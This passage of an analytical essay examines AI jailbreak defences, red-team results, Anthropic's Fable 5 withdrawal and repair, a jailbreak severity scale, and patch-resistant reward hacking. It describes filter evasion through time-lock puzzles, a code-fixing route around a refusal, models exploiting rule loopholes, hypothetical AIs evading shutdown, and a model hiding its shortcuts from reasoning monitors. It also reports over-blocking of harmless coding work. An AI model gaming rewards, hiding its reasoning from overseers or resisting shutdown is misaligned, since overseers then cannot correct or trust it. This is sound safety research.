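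The decline in serious breaks is also less certain than it looks. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old pair and one in 198,000 queries to the final system. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had eight serious breaks in about 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is somewhat stronger evidence. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The researchers report no universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing.

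Even with these reservations, this repair did much more than a refusal patch. It dealt with the weakness behind two groups of attacks and made the system cheaper to run. It also kept patch complexity down, because nobody had to write and maintain a rule for each disguise.

### What an outside filter cannot guarantee

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that filters outside the model cannot be guaranteed to block every jailbreak, even as classifiers improve. Its main result concerns a filter that checks prompts, runs much faster than the model it protects and cannot see the model's internal workings. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which seal a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computing.

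The original puzzle uses repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get N, and then seals the message with the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by N. Someone who knows only N has to start with 2 and square it t times, one step after another, and nobody knows how to speed this up by sharing the work among many computers. The sender, who knows p and q, can instead replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) and get the same answer almost immediately.

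Ball and colleagues combine this with the fact that language models choose words partly at random. Their hypothetical attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle, makes the result look like random digits, and uses those digits to choose the words of an ordinary-looking prompt. The main model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one and can only block such prompts by blocking innocent ones too.

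Filters that check answers have a related problem. Ball and colleagues show that a model can produce harmful answers that a filter cannot distinguish from safe ones, even when the filter has more computing power than the model. This applies when harm is hard to judge, as with a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. A clear recipe for a nerve agent is much closer to that case.

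Like Cohen's proof about viruses, these results rule out a guarantee but don't measure how often real filters fail. The researchers built their models specially, and ordinary chatbots do not look for sealed puzzles in the wording of a prompt. The problem does occur in a simpler form. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitor does not. A developer can reduce that risk by using a stronger monitor, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted model, since the monitor could do the same work.

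"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that safety cannot come from filters external to a model. That goes too far if "safety" means making misuse rare and difficult, which an imperfect filter can do. But the paper's proofs give a good reason to look inside the model, as Anthropic's probe does. The main proof doesn't apply to the probe, because it assumes a filter without access to the model's internals.

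### Layers and accounts

The companies with the strongest safeguards now use most of these methods together. Gleave lists refusal training, probes, and monitors that check the request, the reasoning and the answer. He also lists account monitoring, in which the company looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's conversations and can suspend the account. Companies also leave a wide safety margin by blocking harmless questions that come close to a dangerous subject. Anthropic says that when its cybersecurity classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the system falls back to the older Opus 4.8. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated it as a biology question and switched him to Opus.

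Nasr and colleagues are sceptical about stacking filters. Their attacks got past several detectors at once, although they accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Dung and Mai's arithmetic shows that ten protections that fail together are no better than one, and the detectors Nasr and colleagues tested probably missed many of the same attacks, since most were small classifiers trained on known attacks.

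Cunningham and colleagues checked for this problem. On a set of jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Gleave warns that probes can bring the problem back, because several defences that rely on the same activations may fail together. Both could be right, because one probe can add independent evidence even if a second probe on the same activations may add very little.

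Attacks also differ in how much the model must do for them to succeed. A prompt injection can succeed by causing one short action, such as sending an email. Someone who wants help building a weapon needs a model to understand the goal and give detailed, coherent help over thousands of words, without any monitor noticing. Gleave spent most of a decade believing that attackers would always have the advantage. He now thinks defenders have it for this problem, though he is less hopeful where harmful and legitimate work look alike.

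Account monitoring could help most against adaptive attacks, which need many attempts and leave a record of them. But suspended customers can open new accounts cheaply. Anthropic has tried to block users in China, but Gleave says everyone he knows there has a Claude account from a reseller. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make new accounts more expensive without asking customers to prove who they are. Spam filters similarly became more effective when providers made it harder for senders to start again under a new identity.

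None of these outer layers work once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model without the classifiers and cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer cannot patch the copies. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI systems since November 2023, and by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. None of those safeguards had succeeded if success means that nobody can break them. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

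The time experts needed to jailbreak the models is more encouraging. The institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model in ten minutes with a publicly known method, which worked on 98 per cent of requests. For the later model, an expert needed over seven hours to develop a new attack, which worked on 89 per cent. The institute partly credits deliberative alignment, constitutional classifiers and faster repair of new jailbreaks. The comparison involves only two models, and expert hours are a rough measure, but a rise of more than fortyfold is hard to explain by differences between testers alone.

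The improvement was uneven. In another of the institute's comparisons, experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests to one model, but only ten minutes to find one for another kind of request to the same model. The time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse also varied about tenfold among recent models from different companies.

### What FAR.AI's comparison measured

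In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four leading models on five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues combined their 67 techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They tried every attack on eight requests from each subject. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to 24 more requests, and those that again worked on half went on to the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the full set for one subject.

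| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the $14,000 figure and puts the cost for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity at only $24. These costs all assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because nobody can calculate an average cost from zero successes. If three in every 1,000 random attacks worked, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no successes about 5 per cent of the time.

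The automated graders also missed 23.6 per cent of successful jailbreaks in a check against human judgements. If they missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent on average, below the 75 per cent threshold. The weaker models therefore probably have more universal jailbreaks than were counted, and the zeros for the stronger models are slightly less reassuring.

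The tests' biggest limitation is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, the kind that had beaten the defences Nasr and colleagues tested. Gleave said in an interview that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best OpenAI and Anthropic systems. FAR.AI had also helped Anthropic test earlier versions of its classifiers, so Anthropic may already have fixed some of the weaknesses FAR.AI's testers knew about. The tests used short exchanges, so they provide little evidence about models that carry out long tasks with other software.

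SC Media reported on some of that harder testing when Anthropic launched Fable 5. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to multi-step malicious actions but had not got the model to complete a long attack. The institute warned against comparing these times with those from its other tests, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods. Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards that June, before FAR.AI's comparison.

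FAR.AI's results still show that the best safeguards had advanced well beyond blocking published prompts. Most of the 1,500 attacks were presumably new combinations of known techniques, so a system that had only learned to refuse published prompts would probably have let some through. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in the previous models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These layered systems look progressive in the subjects where their developers had invested.

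That progress can be limited to one subject, as it was with Grok. The expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests to Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, there were about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted jailbreaks much better in biology than in most other subjects. Both companies evidently knew how to build better safeguards but had not extended them to every subject in the test.

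Gleave gives several reasons why biology came first. Companies had made voluntary commitments about it, and safeguards take roughly a year to prepare. Dangerous biology is also easier to separate from ordinary work than malicious programming is. Writing malware that hides deep in an operating system, for example, is similar to writing a printer driver. A company can refuse a few questions about fermentation without losing much business, but programmers are among its most valuable customers, so it can't refuse programming requests as freely.

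### The newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, a term from a draft scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's repair. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, and the claim comes from the developer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards between models.

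The system card also shows how much now depends on the outer layers of defence rather than on the model's own refusals. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. In Anthropic's tests, it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Adding safety instructions to the conversation, as Anthropic does on its public website, improved the results.

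The improvement also inconveniences ordinary users. Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its cyber classifiers while it works to make them more accurate. They block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, which is less capable at almost every cyber task Anthropic tested.

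## One repair examined: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. The model returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier. Anthropic, its critics and outside testers all wrote about this repair, so readers can follow it from the first report to the later revisions.

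### Three days on sale

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that passed risky requests to the older Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average.

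According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about the jailbreak on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to pull the model, with no details of the threat.

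The export control letter arrived at about 5.30 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even those living in the United States, who included many of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CNAS, calls the directive unprecedented and says it came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

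### What the Amazon researchers had done

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2026) quotes. She described the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which they did by hand and in several steps.

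Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. In her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and trying to fix it would make the model worse at defence. She had seen a similar problem in 2013, when an international agreement put export controls on "intrusion software" in language so broad that it also covered defensive work. She later helped negotiate the exemptions.

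In its own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But several weaker models it tested, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight models it listed, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers had tried it on known and planted flaws, which other models might well find. The government was worried about what a model like Mythos could do that others couldn't. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level of capability. A more direct test of the technique would use the same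 prompts on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic reported no such test when it brought Fable 5 back.

Moussouris is right that a filter can't remove a model's ability to find flaws and keep its ability to repair them, but her argument doesn't answer part of the government's concern. Anyone who compares a repaired file with the original can see where the flaw was, so a model that is very good at repairs is also useful for finding ways to break in.

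### The safety margin

Anthropic said the technique had elicited only behaviour that the company blocked as a precaution. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these extra blocks the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 by how dangerous they look, and gives at least 0.8 to any request that would really help an attacker. A user finds a disguise that lowers any request's score by 0.2. If the classifier blocks everything above 0.7, a dangerous request that would normally score 0.85 scores 0.65 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 0.4, the disguise works only for requests that would normally score up to 0.6, none of which are dangerous. But the lower threshold also blocks honest users whose requests score between 0.4 and 0.8.

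Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach. A minor jailbreak reaches the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous territory, but not the core behaviours the classifiers exist to block. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic judged every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute's early testing, which had reached multi-step malicious actions, though not a complete long attack.

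The margin works well against disguises that make a dangerous request look somewhat safer, but it gives less protection when the attacker can get the same help by asking for something ordinary. In the categories that Anthropic published in July, debugging and fixing simple flaws count as benign, while finding flaws that other widely available models can't find counts as high-risk. A request to fix a file could belong in either category, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. The user may not know that, and the classifier can hardly assess it before the model has done the work.

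### What the new classifier did

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training an improved classifier to block the behaviour it described. Anthropic said this blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. It also said the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted.

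Anthropic did not say how many cases it tried or how much they differed from the prompts in the report. It also did not publish how often the classifier blocks related techniques, such as finding the same flaws through a different ordinary programming request. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the fix was ad hoc. The classifier could block the reported technique 99 per cent of the time whether it had learned to recognise disguised searches for flaws or only the Amazon prompts.

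The increase in false positives is also consistent with either a broad or a narrow classifier. A broad one would block more harmless requests because it covers more kinds of requests, and a narrow one would too if it reacted to the wording in the report, because programmers constantly ask chatbots to fix code.

Anthropic gave no figure for that increase, but Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, measured some of its effects. On Mercor's software engineering benchmark, Fable 5 solved 54.8 per cent of tasks after its return, about 10 percentage points less than in June. Mercor attributed the drop to the new classifier. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3 per cent. Fable 5's scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

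In June, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 20 points, and it lost about half of that lead. If Opus 4.8 solved the tasks it took over at its usual rate, the classifier interrupted roughly half of the benchmark's tasks. The true share could be much smaller, since changing models midway can ruin a task that either model would have finished alone. Ordinary sessions may also trigger the classifier less often than these tasks did.

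Anthropic had strong reasons to repair exactly what the report described, because its best public model was off the market and the officials who could bring it back had one documented technique to check. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic said they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but that is an overall judgment and doesn't show how much the patch added. FAR.AI's July comparison, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, found that Fable 5's safeguards held, but it did not compare the two classifiers.

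Other developers have probably learned to fix a publicised case quickly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A company that gets such a call can satisfy the caller fastest by blocking the reported prompts, even if no one has worked out what else the same weakness allows. That can be the right first step in an emergency. But once those prompts stop working, the pressure goes away and the company has less reason to look for the wider weakness.

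### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute lasted partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies contest the severity of what even established outside testers report, set their own timelines for updates and don't guarantee that they will act. Software engineers have long had a shared standard for rating flaws in programs, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

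The draft Anthropic published in July rates jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four factors and add the scores.

| Criterion | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts' work |
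| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

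If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Otherwise the total sets a minimum, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so the same jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been rated serious, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find it then. Every scanner detects it today, so the same jailbreak would get a 0.

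If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the Amazon technique would also get a 0, even though it was simple to use and soon widely known. That rating is reasonable for the outputs in the report, but it could be too low for the technique. If the finders tried the prompts only on easy code, their results would not show whether the same prompts also uncover flaws that weaker models miss.

In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. The system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the criteria in Anthropic's draft.

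### Fewer blocks by November

Anthropic had promised to reduce false positives, and it loosened the safeguards several times over the next four months.

| 2026 | Change | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New cyber classifier for Fable 5 | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases; more harmless coding requests flagged |
| August | New biology safeguards for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology blocks |
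| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The August figure comes from *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Logan Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic's figure for September. The November figures come from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

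The September and November cuts, both of 60 per cent, can't simply be multiplied to conclude that 16 per cent of the original cyber blocks remained. The September figure covers sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the November figure also covers its chat and office products. Without a figure for the July increase, it is also unclear how much of the later improvement only reversed the extra blocks caused by the patch.

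Blocks may have fallen partly because Anthropic now permits more and partly because the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt* that Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, which is close to what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

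The safeguards still interfered with some harmless work in September. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are again the same model, so any gap between their scores should come from the safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that in Anthropic's results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on a programming benchmark because of its cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the system was also on the older model that takes over blocked requests. If so, a false positive can move a harmless user to a model that is easier to attack.

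Anthropic has also changed who can use the model and how, which may help defenders more than another adjustment to the filter. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer the model directly. The company therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. A person has to approve each repair. Someone with a business account could presumably still scan other people's open-source code for flaws, but could not use the tool to ask for an exploit. By November, according to Pogorelec, business customers could use Mythos 5.2 this way without passing the checks that Anthropic requires for direct access.

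## Fixes aimed at a system that optimises around them

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained can find the gaps in its own training, whereas spammers, hackers and Amazon's researchers looked for gaps in somebody else's system. If the developer blocks one way of scoring well without doing the task, the model may find another by chance, and training then reinforces it. This can happen without an attacker and without the model intending to cheat.

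### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, treats this as a foreseeable problem with adding penalties to a goal. Suppose a system ranks its options by how well they serve its goal and puts option X first. The programmers dislike X, so they add a penalty P that they believe covers everything like X. The system then picks the best option left, which may well be X′, the closest thing to X that P doesn't cover, because whatever made X score well probably makes X′ score well too.

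The article imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from its score for using heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. They manage to describe forcible drugging in general, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily. After the last patch it goes back to helping landladies. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, it has become too capable for the programmers to edit.

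Some made-up scores show why the penalties fail. Suppose heroin is worth 100 points, cocaine 98 and helping landladies 40. The first penalty reduces heroin to zero, so the system switches to cocaine and loses two points. It helps landladies only once the programmers have penalised every option worth more than 40. If there are thirty such options, thirty penalties are enough, as with a program that has a fixed number of flaws. But a more capable system can think of more options, so a complete list of penalties may become incomplete.

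Arbital's argument has three preconditions. First, the system must be searching for ways to achieve something, so that it keeps looking when one way is blocked. Second, it must be working somewhere too complicated for the programmers to list all the alternatives, unlike noughts and crosses, where they could check every square. Third, the programmers must be unable to say exactly what they want. Chess programs don't need endless patches to recognise a win, because the rules define checkmate exactly.

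Something similar happened in the early 1980s with Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, and they swapped places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers made swapping slower for the 1982 tournament. Lenat reported that the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. One loophole was for a damaged ship to fire on itself and sink so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

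### What makes a problem patch-resistant

According to a companion article, *Patch resistant*, calling a difficulty patch-resistant means the speaker thinks most simple solutions will fail and "just regenerate it somewhere else". The difficulty may still have a solution, but probably not a simple one. The article gives two usual reasons for patch resistance.

Some strategies help with almost any goal. For example, a system can't achieve much once it is switched off, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to avoid being switched off whatever its goal is. Suppose it deletes its own shutdown code. The programmers penalise that, so it writes code to restart itself after shutting down. They then penalise continuing after a shutdown, so it builds a second system to carry on the work.

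The other reason is that human values are complicated and the programmers' description of them is simple, so each correction rules out one bad reading of the goal and leaves the others. An AI that tries to make people smile might pin their lips into a smile. If the programmers redefine the goal as producing the brain states behind smiling, the AI proposes heroin again.

*Patch resistant* also gives an example from the history of AI. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers who represented knowledge in formal logic had to keep adding rules for exceptions like this. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities, handle the burglar and the earthquake in one compact model. The rules had multiplied because of how researchers represented the problem, and a better representation made most of them unnecessary. A problem can therefore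 be patch-resistant for one method and fairly easy for another.

### Could a system learn the point of the patches?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that a system might work out what its patches have in common. His example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. After its owner forbids it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. The robot could treat such rules as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases of any colour. Armstrong hoped that a varied enough set of patches would teach a system restrictions that nobody had written down, but he left open whether this would work. He also worried that the system might learn to manipulate the people writing the patches.

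Machine learning gives this idea some support, because learning methods often favour simple patterns and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But "don't break vases when the owner will find out" also fits every patch, since the owner only patches breakages they discover. The lesson a system learns depends on what training rewards when nobody notices the damage. Some repairs to language models do carry over to failures nobody tried to fix, which gives Armstrong's hope some support.

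Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on Arbital's article. He thought a system told to maximise something except where an ad hoc penalty applies looked "totally doomed", so he didn't expect anyone to build one. He thought sensible developers would avoid explicitly defined goals altogether. The reply was that advanced systems, including the kind Christiano favoured, would probably end up maximising something over a wide range of options anyway.

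Christiano seems to have been too optimistic about developers. They now train models on tasks that a program marks, and they often respond to cheating by patching that program. But a trained model, unlike the perfect maximiser in Arbital's story, tends to repeat what earned reward in training, including honest work. Researchers have to measure how much it searches for loopholes.

### Seventy-two sets of rules

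In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles Arbital's story. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two came from real regulations, such as US drug patent law and airlines' ticket conditions, without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contained loopholes the researchers had planted, and the last 20 moved those loopholes into invented worlds such as magical academies.

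In each round, a language model read the rules, the scoring system and the patches so far, and wrote six plans. The researchers asked it for a high score but did not tell it to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, worked out which actions each plan involved, estimated their consequences and calculated a score. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers' software turned it into a written patch, which the first model saw in the next round.

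The reward for a plan was

R = η + q

where η is 0 if the plan breaks a patch, 0.5 if it complies, and 1 if it complies and also beats the best score so far. The number q, between 0 and 1, ranks the plan's score within its batch. Plans that broke a patch got no reward at all. A compliant plan with a record score therefore got between 1 and 2, and training strengthened the plans that beat their batch's average.

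After ten rounds on the real regulations, the plans had together exploited an average of 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that historical amendments had closed. About 91 per cent of the exploits matched a historical amendment.

Much of this didn't require training. When Liu and colleagues took the same number of plans from the untrained model without showing it any patches, the plans covered 53.75 per cent of the amendments. The model may have remembered some of these loopholes, because news reports and online forums had described them. When the untrained model saw the growing list of patches, coverage fell to 42.81 per cent. So a list of patches may well narrow what a model proposes without further training, although training under the same kind of list makes a model find more loopholes.

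Training did not always help. On the invented worlds, the trained model reached 52.10 per cent, compared with 60.60 per cent for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because each planted environment has one main loophole, which leaves less to discover after the first success. However, a model trained only on the real regulations did more than 15 percentage points better on both planted sets than models trained on those sets. It had apparently learned something about exploiting rules that carried over to new ones.

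The judging model sometimes matched plans to amendments too loosely. One airline plan combined several tricks, such as booking a connecting flight and getting off at the stopover because the longer ticket costs less. The model counted it as a match for nine of the ten historical amendments, but at least two of those nine deal with return legs, back-to-back tickets or visas, which the plan didn't mention. The model agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs of plans and amendments, so loose matching may not have changed the average much.

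### A hundred rounds of patching

Liu and colleagues then ran five of the real rule systems for 100 rounds.

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Amendments rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
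| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The model kept finding loopholes through all 100 rounds, while the best scores levelled off. Later plans often kept an old mechanism and reworded its description to comply with each patch, as happened with the drug patent and credit card rules. Liu and colleagues concluded that "unless a patch repairs the reward function itself, exploitation persists".

The number of loopholes is not a reliable measure of how badly the patches failed. If later plans reused old mechanisms, the 65 airline loopholes may involve far fewer tricks. The levelling scores also suggest that the patches did some good, because the best airline plan came in round 0, before training had added any patches. In the last round, no plan passed in four of the five environments, and 17 per cent passed in the airline one. That is presumably one plan out of six, so these figures are weak evidence,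 but they hardly show that the patches failed completely.

The patches were also fairly crude. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them automatically, and many addressed the words or scores in a plan instead of the mechanism behind it, so the experiment in effect tested a long series of ad hoc fixes. It also rewarded any compliant plan with a high score, so the model had no reason to learn the general purpose of the rules, which Armstrong hoped a system might learn.

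### Why heavier penalties changed little

Liu and colleagues also tried penalising bad outcomes more heavily. In the social media rules, for instance, a plan lost 10 points if the platform removed a post and 100 if it suspended the account. The researchers multiplied such penalties by factors from 0 to 20 across all 32 real rule systems. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely reduced the share of amendments that the model rediscovered.

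A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a plan gains G points and has probability p of leading to a suspension. If the penalty is multiplied by λ, its expected score is

G − 100λp

A plan with G = 20 and p = 0.1 scores 10 at the ordinary penalty and −180 at twenty times that penalty. A similar plan that never leads to a suspension scores 20 at both penalties. Raising λ therefore makes the risky plan useless but leaves the safer loophole as attractive as before. The model may take longer to find that loophole, which would explain the delay.

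Other attempts to restrain training also had modest effects. In three of the rule systems, ordinary training rediscovered 70 per cent of the amendments on average. The most successful restraint, making the model's plans less varied, reduced this to 57 per cent. If each system had ten amendments, as the results suggest, that is 17 out of 30 instead of 21, so chance could account for much of the difference.

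The model's own safeguards helped even less. It often refused when the researchers bluntly asked it to find and exploit a loophole, but almost never refused when they framed the same task as getting a high score. When they asked it to review its plans, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative.

Liu and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a mechanism and don't try to estimate damage to real institutions. The institutions they studied were simulations, a language model judged the outcomes, and the trained models were fairly small, with published weights. The main model had 30 billion parameters, and the results held on four others. Liu and colleagues tested few defences, and they say that the failure of those defences doesn't show that none can work.

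### A penalty that hid the evidence

An accident at Google shows how a penalty can affect what a model reveals about its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of cheating. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

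The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, as measured by terms related to cheating in its reasoning. But features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common in the solutions themselves, so the penalty would have seemed to be working only to someone who looked at the first figure alone. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

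If cheating rose as much as those features did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still discussed most of its shortcuts, but often in words that a simple search would miss.

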